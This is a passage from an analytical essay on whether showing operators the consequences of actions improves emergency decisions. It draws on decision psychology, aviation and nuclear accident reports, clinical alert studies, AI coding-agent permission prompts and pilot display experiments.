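The people in these experiments compared options set out for them. Experts often work differently, according to Gary Klein, a psychologist who in the 1980s began interviewing fire commanders about their hardest decisions. Klein found that they seldom compared options side by side. A commander would recognise the kind of situation, think of a typical response and imagine carrying it out in that particular place, a step Klein calls mental simulation. If the commander imagined the response working, he or she gave the order, and otherwise adjusted it or tried the next idea.

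In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a commander who had to rescue a barely conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign below an overpass. He imagined using two kinds of harness and foresaw problems with each. He then imagined the whole rescue with a ladder belt, found no problem and went ahead. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the commander had not pictured how loosely one would fit a slender woman. She slipped out of it during the lift, and a firefighter caught her.

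Consequence disclosure could supply the missing detail in a case like this. An operator who imagines stopping A, fixing the bearing and restarting will find nothing wrong with the plan unless they think of the empty air tanks. One line about the restart would be enough to remind them, and they could then imagine a better plan, such as warning the hospital and reducing the load on A.

A display that gives the whole prediction might replace the operator's own mental simulation. This would save time, but the operator may know facts that the computer doesn't, such as that the fitter with the keys to the compressor room is at home asleep. Imagining what should happen next also helps the operator check the diagnosis, because they will notice if the plant does something else. An operator who only reads the prediction has less reason to notice when it is wrong.

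In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) found that people were more willing to let somebody else choose from a menu of investments when they had to consider the choice. This was true even of experienced decision-makers. If operators respond the same way, showing them many consequences could lead some to accept the system's recommendation without weighing it or the consequences.

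### Testable predictions

Suppose every version of a screen recommends shutting down A, and only the consequences shown differ. The research suggests the following effects, compared with showing only the recommendation.

| Consequences on the screen | Predicted effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of shutting down only | More waiting | Omission bias; regret about acting |
| Harms of waiting only | Less waiting | Regret about not acting |
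| Both, in similar detail | A smaller shift towards waiting than with the harms of shutting down alone | Regret possible either way |
| Both, with a long list for shutting down and one line for waiting | More waiting than with similar detail | Support theory |
| Harms of shutting down, with "cannot be undone" | More waiting than without the label | Preference for reversible choices |

The prediction about showing both sides is less certain than the prediction about showing only the harms of shutting down. Ritov and Baron added matching detail about the flu, and it did nothing to restore people's willingness to vaccinate. But they never hid the flu's death rate, so they did not test what happens when people first learn about the harm from inaction.

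An experiment would also need cases in which waiting is right and cases in which it is wrong. In the example with the uncertain temperature sensor, a display that only made people more cautious would seem to help when the tanks were empty but not when they were full. If the experimenters tested only empty tanks, they could mistake a general reluctance to act for better judgement.

Experimenters could test whether a display aids mental simulation or replaces it by making some of its predictions wrong and asking half the operators to describe what they expect before they see each prediction. If the display normally replaces the operators' own simulation, the half who had to imagine the outcome first should catch more of the errors.

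### From students to trained operators

The best evidence here on omission bias in trained professionals comes from doctors. *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005) reports on 125 lung specialists, a quarter of the 500 the researchers contacted by post. Each doctor received one of two versions of three cases. In a case about a possible blood clot in the lung, 71% chose an inferior course when it meant leaving things as they were, compared with 53% in the other version. The figures were 50% and 29% in a case of septic shock, and a case about tube feeding showed no clear difference. Expertise therefore does not remove the effect, although the study cannot separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the existing treatment, and the doctors were responding to written cases.

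Control-room operators may behave differently. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people in a position of responsibility tended to favour action, and operators are responsible for the plant. Their training also gives them a standard response to many alarms. To an operator who has practised shutting down engines with hot bearings, stopping A may feel normal and leaving it running may feel bold. The prospect of regret and blame could then push the operator towards the shutdown, even on the day when the tanks are empty.

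Time pressure could alter the results further. Spranca and colleagues paid the students in their first experiment by the hour and asked for written reasons because they wanted people's most careful judgements. An operator with several alarms sounding may read only one line of a display. A long list of harms could then have less influence than a short warning, which is the reverse of what support theory suggests. The direction of these effects is worth testing with operators, but the percentages from studies of vaccines, posters and hypothetical patients do not indicate how large the effects would be.

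## Accident reports and routine confirmation prompts

Investigators have reconstructed how trained operators chose in several real emergencies. Their reports can establish what the operators knew, what the procedures required and which consequences no display showed. These details matter because showing consequences can supply missing knowledge about outcomes, but it helps much less when an operator has misdiagnosed the fault or reached for the wrong lever.

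### Fuel instructions on Qantas flight 32

An engine on an Airbus A380 burst four minutes after take-off from Singapore on 4 November 2010. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), fragments damaged about 650 wires and punctured the left wing, which began to leak fuel.

The A380's monitoring function, ECAM, displays a procedure for each fault it detects. If there are several faults, it puts the most important procedure first, and the pilots finish one before starting the next. A status page, which lists the failed systems, the limits on the rest of the flight and the effects of the completed procedures, appears only after the last procedure. On this flight it appeared about 36 minutes after the engine failed. The crew therefore had to decide on each procedure before seeing the summary of its effects.

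The crew started a fuel transfer as part of the procedure for the failed engine. When later messages about the fuel system appeared, they decided against any further transfer because they did not know whether the system was intact. David Evans, a senior check captain on the flight deck, said in Australian Flying's *Inside the Qantas A380 engine emergency* that the crew did not want to open valves and move fuel through a visibly damaged wing. The crew received a message to move fuel forward from the tail to correct the aircraft's balance, and the next message showed that this transfer was unavailable.

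The crew needed to know where the fuel would go if they transferred it, and how much imbalance the aircraft could tolerate if they did not. The computer probably could not have predicted the first, because the damage had also disabled much of the fuel system's monitoring and control. A stored message such as "transfer will restore balance" might have been false. Predicting the second was more feasible. Evans put the final imbalance at nearly ten tonnes, and in simulator tests after the accident the pilots kept control at every imbalance they tried. The testers rated the effect on handling as minor. Telling the crew this would have supported their decision not to transfer fuel, and might have saved them some time.

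The captain, Richard de Crespigny, has said that many of the fuel and hydraulic checklists were wrong because of failed sensors and faulty system logic. The crew looked for confirmation from related systems before acting, a rule de Crespigny (2012) states in *QF32 Book* as "Never act on a single indication." Airbus, however, told the ATSB that every message corresponded to a real condition of the aircraft. These accounts conflict, although a message can be correct about low pressure and still come with a remedy that assumes undamaged pipes. The crew also doubted a warning about hydraulics on the undamaged side, but they followed the procedure after checking two other displays.

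ECAM also failed to combine the faults. In an interview with Shorrock (2019) in *QF32*, the captain said that ECAM did not use the loss of roll control and the fuel imbalances to predict whether he could control the aircraft when it slowed to land. He found out by slowing down at a safe height, extending the flaps in stages and watching how the controls responded. This let him learn the consequences of each change while he could still reverse it.

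One program on board did predict a consequence, the distance needed to land. The crew first entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight, although the real weight was 41 tonnes higher. The program applied a safety margin to each failure separately, found the runway too short and displayed "no result". When the crew entered the real weight, different rules applied the margin only once, and the program predicted that the heavier aircraft could stop. (Evans remembers that they got an answer by leaving out three or four minor failures.)

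| Landing on the 4,000-metre runway | Runway left over |
|---|---|
| First calculation on board | No result |
| Second calculation on board | 100 m |
| Actual landing | About 150 m |
| Simulator, maximum braking | 1,000 to 1,500 m |
| Manufacturer's later analysis, maximum braking | 1,700 m |

The captain did not use maximum braking throughout the landing, so the actual landing does not show that the second calculation was accurate. The program's margins were reasonable for one failure but became unreasonably large when it multiplied them together. The ATSB warned that such overly conservative results could lead a crew to delay landing or fly to another airport. For this crew, that would have meant more time in the air with a leaking wing.

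### Fuel balancing with and without a leak

In August 2001 the pilots of Air Transat flight 236, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic, made the fuel transfer that the Qantas crew later refused to make. Fuel was leaking at the right engine. The FAA's *Airbus A330-243* describes how the aircraft automatically moved fuel forward from its tail, sending more to the right wing to keep the wings balanced. According to OGHFA's *In-Flight Fuel Imbalance Error*, part of a guide to human factors for airlines, this delayed the imbalance message by about 15 minutes. The pilots then balanced the tanks from memory without consulting the written checklist, which began with a caution against using it if they suspected a leak. Both engines eventually ran out of fuel, and the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores.

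The designers had put a caution in the checklist about when the procedure would do harm, but it could help only pilots who opened the checklist and suspected a leak. A display could have compared the fuel on board with the amount the engines had burned, and warned that a transfer would feed a leak.

Twenty years later, another crew made the opposite mistake. The ATSB's *Diversion due to fuel imbalance and engine shutdown* (2024) describes a Qantas Boeing 737 flight from Perth to Adelaide. A fuel valve left open after a transfer on the ground let the right engine draw fuel from the left tank. When the imbalance warning appeared, the crew suspected a leak and shut down a working engine. The ATSB found that the checklist did too little to help them recognise an open valve. It also cited stress, a sense of time pressure as they approached open water, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour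 evidence for what one already believes.

A more forceful warning about leaks might have helped the first crew but would only have encouraged the second. Both crews needed a way to tell a leak from an open valve before any prediction about the remedy could be reliable.

### Shutting down the wrong engine

On 8 January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 climbing out of London. The aircraft shook and the pilots smelled burning. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reconstructed what followed in its *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400* (1990). The commander thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, which led him to suspect the right engine. He asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer began to say the left, then said the right. Nineteen seconds after the shaking started, the commander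 ordered him to throttle back the right engine.

The shaking stopped within two seconds. The pilots had switched off the automatic throttle at the same time, and the AAIB explains that even a slight reduction in throttle demand can help a damaged engine to recover. That probably steadied the left engine, but the pilots took the end of the shaking as proof that they had chosen correctly. About a minute and a half later they cut off the right engine's fuel. They flew on for more than 16 minutes with the damaged engine running. It lost power 900 feet above the ground, and 54 seconds later the aircraft crashed short of the runway near Kegworth, killing 47 people.

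The pilots needed to be told that the remaining engine was the damaged one, not that only one engine would remain. A prompt using current readings could have displayed, "You will depend on engine 1, vibration at maximum." But that reading was already on the instrument panel, and the AAIB found that the pilots had not taken in the engine indications before acting. The commander had flown only 23 hours on this version of the 737 and the first officer 53. In a similar failure that June, another airline's commander identified the damaged engine solely from its vibration indicator, because the other engine instruments all looked alike to him. His first officer said that the small instruments were hard to read while the aircraft was shaking.

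Disclosure might have done more good at the second step, when the pilots cut off the fuel. They could reverse the throttling in seconds, but restarting an engine takes longer, and their attempt near the ground failed. If they had left the right engine idling, they could have used it when the left one lost power. Two days after that June failure, a different British Midland crew throttled back a damaged engine, left it at idle and landed safely. But the Kegworth pilots had reported what looked like an engine fire, and leaving a burning engine running is dangerous, so a useful display would have had to show the risks of both shutting the engine down and leaving it on.

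The crew of TransAsia flight 235 had much less time. Their ATR 72 propeller aircraft crashed into the Keelung River in Taipei on 4 February 2015, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. The right engine's propeller had feathered, meaning its blades had turned edge-on to the air and stopped producing thrust. The captain shut down the working left engine 46 seconds later, according to AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015). Investigators found that an intermittent fault in the automatic feathering unit may have caused the feathering, FlightGlobal reports. According to a summary of the final report by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, the fault had appeared before the aircraft left the ground, and the crew should have abandoned the take-off.

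Eight seconds before the crash, the captain realised he had shut down the wrong engine. "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle," he said, according to South China Morning Post's *Pilot in crashed TransAsia flight shut down plane's only working engine*. Reuters reported in The Express Tribune that he had failed simulator training the previous year, partly because he did not know enough about handling an engine failure on take-off. Haste and weak training therefore explain his mistake better than ignorance of what happens to an aircraft without thrust.

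Even so, a prompt could have been more accurate here than at Kegworth, because the aircraft had automatically feathered the right propeller. When the captain moved the left lever, the prompt could have warned, "Engine 1 is your only source of thrust." But he would have had to read or hear it within a second or two. A device that physically blocked the lever might work better, although it would also block a pilot who had a good reason to move it.

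The crash of Jeju Air flight 2216 may raise similar questions. The Boeing 737 landed without its wheels down at Muan in South Korea on 29 December 2024, overran the runway and hit an embankment containing concrete, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. In their preliminary report of January 2025, South Korean investigators established that both engines had taken in birds and that both flight recorders stopped about four minutes before the impact. They did not establish why the wheels were up, what the pilots did with the engines, or what the pilots believed about the wheels or the engines, so we cannot tell from the report whether consequence disclosure would have helped.

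### Delaying a costly action at Davis-Besse

On 9 June 1985 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost its supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor by boiling in two steam generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its investigation as *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985). An operator who meant to start the backup supply pressed the wrong pair of buttons and cut it off from both steam generators. The crew soon corrected this slip, but by then the backup pumps had shut themselves down.

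The emergency procedure called for feed and bleed, a last resort in which operators pump cold water into the reactor system and let hot, radioactive water escape into the containment building. This cools the reactor but contaminates the building, and the clean-up can keep the plant shut for a long time. The shift supervisor knew about the procedure but held off because he expected the staff working on the pumps to restore the feedwater soon. They did so after about 12 minutes without feedwater, and the reactor core was undamaged.

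He already knew about the contamination, so a warning about it would not have helped. It was harder to judge how long he could wait before the last resort became unreliable, and how likely the staff were to fix the pumps by then. Suppose, with invented figures, that feed and bleed causes 100 units of harm and core damage causes 10,000. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1% chance of core damage. A display of the time remaining would have helped him judge that chance. Emphasizing the contamination could have made him more reluctant to use feed and bleed, and omission bias would add to that reluctance.

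His decision may have been reasonable, but the successful repair does not prove it. If the pumps had failed again, people might have judged the same delay a disastrous gamble.

### Hindsight and selection

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how knowing an outcome distorts judgements like these, an effect called hindsight bias. His subjects read about historical events, and some also learned how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it more probable than the others did, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know it. The Qantas crew's refusal to transfer fuel looks wise partly because they landed safely.

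Pilots may also be unable to remember why they acted as they did. The first officer at Kegworth could not remember what he had seen on the instruments that led him to choose the right-hand engine. On the Qantas flight, the cockpit recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, so it had lost the crew's early discussions by the time the last engine stopped. The ATSB rebuilt the sequence of events from computer data and the pilots' recollections. The computer data show which displays the pilots looked at, but not why they declined an instruction.

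Selection bias arises because investigators mostly study failures, along with a few spectacular escapes. Suppose 1,000 crews receive an instruction to transfer fuel, and following it is safe for 990 and disastrous for 10. If every crew obeys, the accident files will include the 10 disasters but not the 990 safe transfers, and someone who reads only those files might conclude that pilots should refuse such instructions. Accident reports can therefore suggest what a display should contain, but they cannot show how often it would help or harm.

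### Two-person confirmation

Airlines already guard against pilots moving the wrong control. On the A380, both pilots must positively identify certain switches before either operates one. Typically, one pilot puts a hand on the control and names it, and the other looks and confirms before the first pilot moves it.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it is independent. Suppose that one pilot in 100 reaches for the wrong lever and that a careful colleague misses one such error in 100. Together they would let through one error in 10,000 attempts. If the colleague agrees without looking half the time, the rate rises to about one in 200.

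Confirmation is good at catching slips, because the second pilot can see which lever the first is holding. It is weaker against a shared misdiagnosis. At Kegworth, both pilots wrongly believed the fault was in the right-hand engine, so checking that they had hold of that engine's lever would have found nothing wrong. On the TransAsia flight, the check was of no use because the captain did not wait for it. The cockpit recorder captured the second pilot asking him to wait and cross-check when he announced that he was pulling back engine one.

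The standard exchange also confirms which control a pilot is about to move, but not what will happen next. A crew could add one sentence, such as "that leaves us with engine one, vibration at maximum". This would take a few seconds and make the second pilot look at the engine that would stay running. But as with any routine phrase, pilots could come to say it without looking.

### Repeated warnings and clinical alerts

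People respond less to something the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) measured it in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* by scanning people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply the second time a warning appeared, but fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

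Many people still heed warnings despite habituation. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. For warnings about malicious software, they clicked through 23% in Chrome and 7% in Firefox. The two browsers had different users and designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording.

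Doctors see similar interruptions when they prescribe drugs. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Override rates don't measure how many overrides were mistakes. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode about 53% of 157,483 alerts in outpatient care. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged roughly half of them appropriate. Many of the alerts were evidently wrong for the patient, so a doctor who obeyed them all would have made different errors.

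The number of alerts seems to matter as well as their age. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders for the same patient also lowered acceptance. But responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time. One more prompt may therefore work poorly in a control room where dozens of alarms are sounding, even if the operators have never seen it before.

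Making an alert harder to override can also cause harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the block delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, and the researchers stopped the trial early. How often a prompt prevents an action is a poor measure of the prompt if the action is sometimes right.

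### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, have created a new kind of routine confirmation prompt. A coding agent may ask its user for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. In a March 2026 article on the "auto mode" of its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

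Like the acceptance rates in the island example, this figure does not show whether people's reliance is appropriate. If 10 of every 1,000 requests would do damage, a user who approves 930 could have refused all 10 of the damaging ones or none of them.

Many users stop answering confirmation prompts one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. They may be watching the agent and stepping in when needed instead of approving each action in advance. That works for an edit they can undo, but if the agent deletes a database with no backup, they step in too late. The figures also compare different people, and users who distrusted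 the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

Another approach is to ask users for confirmation less often. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can reach, cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Users might give the remaining requests more attention, but the 84% figure does not measure how well they judged those requests.

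### Asking again or stating the consequence

A prompt that reads only "Are you sure?" gives operators a second chance to notice a slip, but it gives no new information to those who have misjudged the situation and are already sure. For the hot engine on the island, a prompt that states the consequence would read, "A cannot restart for about six hours, and B will overload." This can change the mind of an operator who meant to press the button.

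Some experiments come close to comparing accident reports with routine confirmation prompts. In *Reading This May Harm Your Computer*, Modic and Anderson (2014) varied the text of warnings about malicious websites. They concluded that people were more inclined to heed a warning that clearly described what could go wrong, in non-technical terms, than one that made a vague threat. Their subjects reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do when they want to see a page.

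Harbach and colleagues (2014) tested showing personal consequences on the screen that asks Android users to accept an app's permissions. The new screen added examples from the user's own phone, such as photographs the app would be able to delete. People paid more attention to the permissions and more often chose apps that asked for fewer of them. The new screen was both more vivid and more informative, so either difference could explain the result.

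In a trial with doctors, Duke and colleagues (2013) added the patient's recent laboratory results to alerts about drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The doctors were no more likely to follow these alerts than the ordinary ones, even for high-risk patients. The laboratory results helped doctors work out the danger but did not state what would happen to the patient, so the trial only partly tested consequence disclosure.

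People can also obey a better warning without understanding it. Felt and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections, using simpler text and making the safe choice more prominent. Nearly 30% more users chose safety, which the researchers credited to the visual design, but they did not succeed in making the warning well understood. A browser company can accept that result because leaving the page is nearly always safe. On the island, neither button is always safe, so an operator gains little by following the more prominent one without understanding the warning.

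None of these experiments compared a bare question with a predicted consequence among trained operators dealing with several faults. They do suggest that a fixed sentence such as "this action may be irreversible" would soon become as easy to ignore as "Are you sure?" A prompt could instead appear only when the tanks are empty. If they are empty at one shutdown in ten, operators would see the prompt a tenth as often, and they would learn something from it each time. But they would probably also come to treat its absence as a sign that A can restart, so a broken pressure sensor could mislead them by keeping the prompt from appearing.

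## Pilot experiments with displays of failure effects and implications

Unlike an action, a failure has effects even if nobody does anything. On the island, the air leak removes the ability to restart, but shutting down A causes the six-hour power cut. An operator who knows only about the leak still has to work out what it means for the shutdown.

Most displays that researchers have tested with airline pilots show the effects of failures. A display from the University of York also showed the effects of the actions the pilot could take, which brings it closer to consequence disclosure.

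### Choosing which function to switch off

Some modern airliners run many electronic functions on a shared pool of computers. The Airbus A380 has 80 computing modules, each running up to 21 functions. If a module fails, the aircraft can move its functions to working modules, but there may not be room for all of them, in which case some functions must be switched off. The effects of switching one off are hard to foresee because the functions depend on one another and matter more in some phases of flight than in others.

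Montano, McDermid and Cairns (2011) tested a decision-support system that works out possible configurations after a fault and leaves the choice to the pilot, in *Effective Naturalistic Decision Support for Dynamic Reconfiguration Onboard Modern Aircraft*. Montano's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Safety-Critical Systems* (2011), also describes the design and gives its aim as supporting the strategies people already use to make decisions. One of these strategies was mental simulation, which Klein had seen in fire commanders.

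Thirteen qualified Boeing 737 pilots each flew six short simulations. A fault appeared 30 to 120 seconds into each simulation. The system then offered two configurations, one of which was wrong. Each configuration switched off a different critical function. The researchers asked the pilots to finish the procedure correctly and as quickly as they could.

The pilots used three versions of the display, with two simulations for each. The first gave only a description of the fault and a diagnosis. The second added a schematic, and the third added everything else in this table.

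| Field | Published example | First appears in |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Power generator L.1 failed | Description only |
| Schematic | Diagram of the affected systems, with the overheating generator | Description and schematic |
| Implications | Waypoint generator disabled | Full display |
| Impact | Arrows for safety and comfort | Full display |
| Explanations | Elevator feel system required in current mode; triple redundancy required for safety | Full display |
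| Uncertainty | 79% | Full display |

The "implications" field is consequence disclosure in a very short form. It names what the aircraft will lose if the pilot accepts the configuration, and the pilot can switch to the other configuration and compare. But the published screen has no line for what happens if the pilot accepts neither, and none for whether the pilot could reverse the choice later. (It is also unclear at first sight whether "Uncertainty: 79%" means that the system is 79% sure or 79% unsure.)

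The pilots did better with each version.

| | Description only | Description and schematic | Full display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 15 of 26 | 20 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Mean decision time | 36.8 s | 35.0 s | 28.6 s |
| Clicks on the configuration buttons | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 71.9 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Frustration (0–100) | 61.2 | 52.3 | 25.0 |
| Self-rated performance (0–100) | 54.6 | 58.1 | 78.9 |

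With the first version, the pilots were close to guessing. Someone tossing a coin for 26 answers would get 15 or more right about 28% of the time. The pilots' result is not surprising, because a description of a failed generator does not tell them which of two functions the aircraft can spare. The experiment therefore compared the full display with one that gave very little help, and almost any relevant information might have improved on that.

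### Practice and other explanations

All the pilots used the three versions in the same order, so they had already dealt with four faults on the same equipment by the time they reached the full display. Practice alone could have produced the rise in accuracy and the fall in times. The researchers could have separated the effects of practice and the display by varying the order between pilots.

Practice could explain the gain in accuracy better than the drops in decision time and frustration. People usually learn most in their first few attempts, and accuracy followed that pattern, with five more correct decisions in the second pair of simulations and only two more in the third. Decision time fell by less than two seconds after the first pair but by more than six after the second, even though the full display gave the pilots more to read. Frustration also fell mainly after the second pair.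 This gives some reason to think the full display made the choice quicker and less frustrating, but much less reason to credit it with the gain in accuracy.

The statistics cannot settle this question. Montano and colleagues report a significant difference in accuracy across the three versions (p ≈ 0.029), but their test statistic matches a calculation that treats all 26 decisions with each version as independent, although each pilot made two of them. The step that matters most here, from the schematic to the full display, added only two correct decisions. In an exact paired test, a difference of two cannot produce a p-value below 0.5, however the individual decisions are matched.

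Even if the last step did help, the implications may not have been the reason, because they never appeared without the explanations. In the published example, the implication is that the waypoint generator will be off. The explanation is that in the current mode the aircraft needs its elevator feel system, which gives the pilot's controls their resistance. The explanation alone could lead a pilot to reject a configuration that switched off that system. To find out what the implications add, the researchers would have needed a fourth version with the implications but no explanations, and ideally a fifth with the explanations but no implications.

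The smaller number of clicks is also ambiguous. The researchers took repeated switching between configurations as a sign of confusion, but pilots also switch to compare the consequences of the two options. Fewer clicks could therefore mean that the pilots understood the choice sooner or that they compared the options less.

When the pilots compared the displays at the end of the session, they also judged that the full display gave them the best situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on. This is good evidence of which display they preferred, but it isn't a test of what they knew. Testing that would have meant stopping the simulation to ask them, for example, which systems were still working.

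### Feeling competent and being right

The researchers had not expected the rise in self-rated performance. They suggested that the pilots felt more competent because the full display was less ambiguous, and cited support theory, according to which a more detailed description can strengthen belief.

Self-rated performance followed the amount of information shown more closely than it followed the number of correct decisions. When the schematic appeared, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and self-rated performance by only 3.5 points on its scale. When the implications and explanations appeared, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points and self-rated performance by 21 points.

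The ratings also do not measure calibrated confidence. Confidence is calibrated if people are right as often as they expect to be. For example, a pilot who is 80% sure of each of ten decisions should get about eight right. To measure calibration, pilots must state a probability for each decision, preferably before they learn the outcome. These pilots gave a single rating for each version of the display on a workload questionnaire, and a score of 79 on that scale does not mean a 79% chance of being right.

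The average rating also doesn't show how sure the pilots were of the decisions that matter most, the four they still got wrong with the full display. If they were hesitant, they might have checked again or asked a colleague. But if they were as sure of these four as of the other 22, the display had made their mistakes harder to catch.

### Wrong advice with a warning label

In the first experiment, the system always presented its information as fully reliable. The second experiment tested what happened when it did not. The pilots knew that the system could be wrong, and they could either accept the single configuration it offered or switch to a safe mode.

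To build trust, the researchers first gave each pilot correct advice marked as fully reliable. They then gave wrong advice, labeled "low" reliability for one group and "medium" for the other. The degrees of freedom in the analysis imply that 12 pilots took part, six in each group.

Medium reliability made the decision harder. Averaged over both tests, pilots in the medium group took 41.9 seconds to decide and those in the low group took 32.6. These averages understate the gap because they include the first test, which was the same for everybody. If the two groups took equally long on that test, they took about 52 and 33 seconds on the second, where the advice was wrong. The medium group also reported higher workload and frustration. A label that gives no clear reason to accept or reject the advice seems to leave the checking to the pilot, which may be what a designer wants if there is time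 for it.

Montano and colleagues also concluded that the low label helped pilots discard wrong advice, but their results do not support this. They did not publish how many pilots accepted or rejected the advice, and they acknowledged that the experiment was too small for firm conclusions about accuracy. The experiment also could not test their prediction that pilots would spot wrong advice more easily with a low label than with no label, because no pilot received wrong advice without a label.

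The experiment also included no correct advice marked "low", so it could not measure appropriate reliance. If advice with this label were right 40% of the time, a pilot who rejected all of it would be wrong in 40% of cases, but would have scored perfectly in this experiment. That pilot would have learned to obey the label instead of the advice, without judging whether the advice was correct.

The second experiment gives another reason to be careful with self-ratings. The pilots rated their performance at 83 when the advice was right and at 59 when it was wrong, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

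### NASA's pictures of failed systems

Researchers at NASA worked on the problem of the long text checklists that crews read after a failure. Much of that text lists what no longer works. A synoptic page shows the same information as a diagram. In *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues tested such pages with 12 airline crews in a Boeing 737 simulator.

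One of the two failures was a leak that emptied a hydraulic system. This disabled one autopilot, the automatic brakes and the normal flap controls, among other things. The crew could still extend the flaps with an electric motor, but this took about two minutes, so they had to allow for the delay when planning the approach. In the other failure, a blocked sensor made the captain's airspeed indicator read too high. A false overspeed warning sounded continuously, and the automatic throttle responded by cutting thrust, which slowed the aircraft.

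The new pages coloured in the failed systems. They also showed the landing distance after the hydraulic leak, and engine power and nose-up angles known to be safe for the airspeed failure. Without the pages, crews had to look these numbers up in tables.

Each crew handled one failure with the standard display and the other with the new one. A second set of experiments at NASA, which ended in 2019 and involved 68 pilots in 34 crews, followed the same general idea. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues summarise them in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*. Crews in both projects finished their checklists sooner with the new pages. The 737 times below are medians and the others are means.

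| Failure | Standard display and checklist | New pages and shorter checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulics, 737 study | 8.0 min | 4.7 min |
| Airspeed, 737 study | 6.6 min | 2.5 min |
| Hydraulics, later series | 12 min 54 s | 8 min 57 s |
| Airspeed, later series | 12 min 25 s | 9 min 21 s |

The new pages always had shorter checklists, since the diagram was meant to replace text. In the 737 study, the researchers cut the hydraulic checklist by a quarter and the airspeed checklist by half. If the time to finish a checklist is proportional to its length, the cuts alone would have reduced the times to 6.0 and 3.3 minutes. The further reductions of 1.3 and 0.8 minutes could be due to the diagrams. Practice could also account for some of this, because all 12 crews used the standard display for their first failure and the new one for their second, after an uneventful flight with the new display.

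A shorter checklist helps a crew with a failing aircraft. The researchers point out that it can move an important step from the second page to the first, where the crew will reach it before air traffic control interrupts. But someone could shorten a checklist without predicting anything, so these results do not show what the prediction added.

### Better decisions or faster checklists

The 737 study also recorded a few decisions. In the airspeed failure, five of the six crews with the new pages declared an emergency, compared with two of the six without them. The researchers counted this as the better choice because it gets a crew priority and help from air traffic control. They called the difference significant without reporting a test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.24, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter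 of the time if the pages made no difference. In the hydraulic failure, all 12 crews declared an emergency.

The sixth crew with the new pages believed the false overspeed warning and descended before looking at either the synoptic page or the checklist. The descent made the aircraft actually exceed its speed limit. A display can only help with decisions the crew makes after reading it, which may be after the first few seconds of an emergency.

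One crew with the standard display forgot to look up the landing distance after the hydraulic failure. The new pages already showed the landing distance, and no crew using them made an error on that checklist. Putting a prediction where people will see it plausibly helps prevent such errors, although the evidence is one crew's mistake.

The pilots gave the new pages a median usability score of 90 out of 100, compared with 80 for the standard display with electronic checklists, but their ratings of workload and flight safety did not differ. In the later series, Etherington and colleagues concluded that crews also understood the failures better. They based this on how crews talked and pointed at the diagram and on what pilots told them afterwards, but did not use a scored test of understanding.

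These pages mostly showed effects of the failure, though some items came closer to showing the effect of an action. The landing distance was a prediction of what would happen if the crew landed with the flaps they had left. The hydraulic page in the later series included the phrase "do not autoland", which warns against an action but does not describe the result. None of the published examples compared two courses of action, such as landing now and holding until the checklist was complete.

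The crews also had little reason to doubt their procedures, because each scenario had one main cause and the correct checklist was safe to follow to the end. Finishing sooner is a good sign in those conditions. On the island, however, the bearing procedure leads to a shutdown that the crew cannot reverse, so an operator who finished it in half the time would have had half as long to think before making the mistake.

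### When the procedure adds to the confusion

Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, and his colleagues ran a harder test, comparing four warning systems under cascading failures, in which one fault sets off others. Such a comparison can help an airline choose between systems, but it cannot isolate the value of information about consequences, because complete warning systems can also differ in how they sort alarms, how they word them and how far they guide the pilot.

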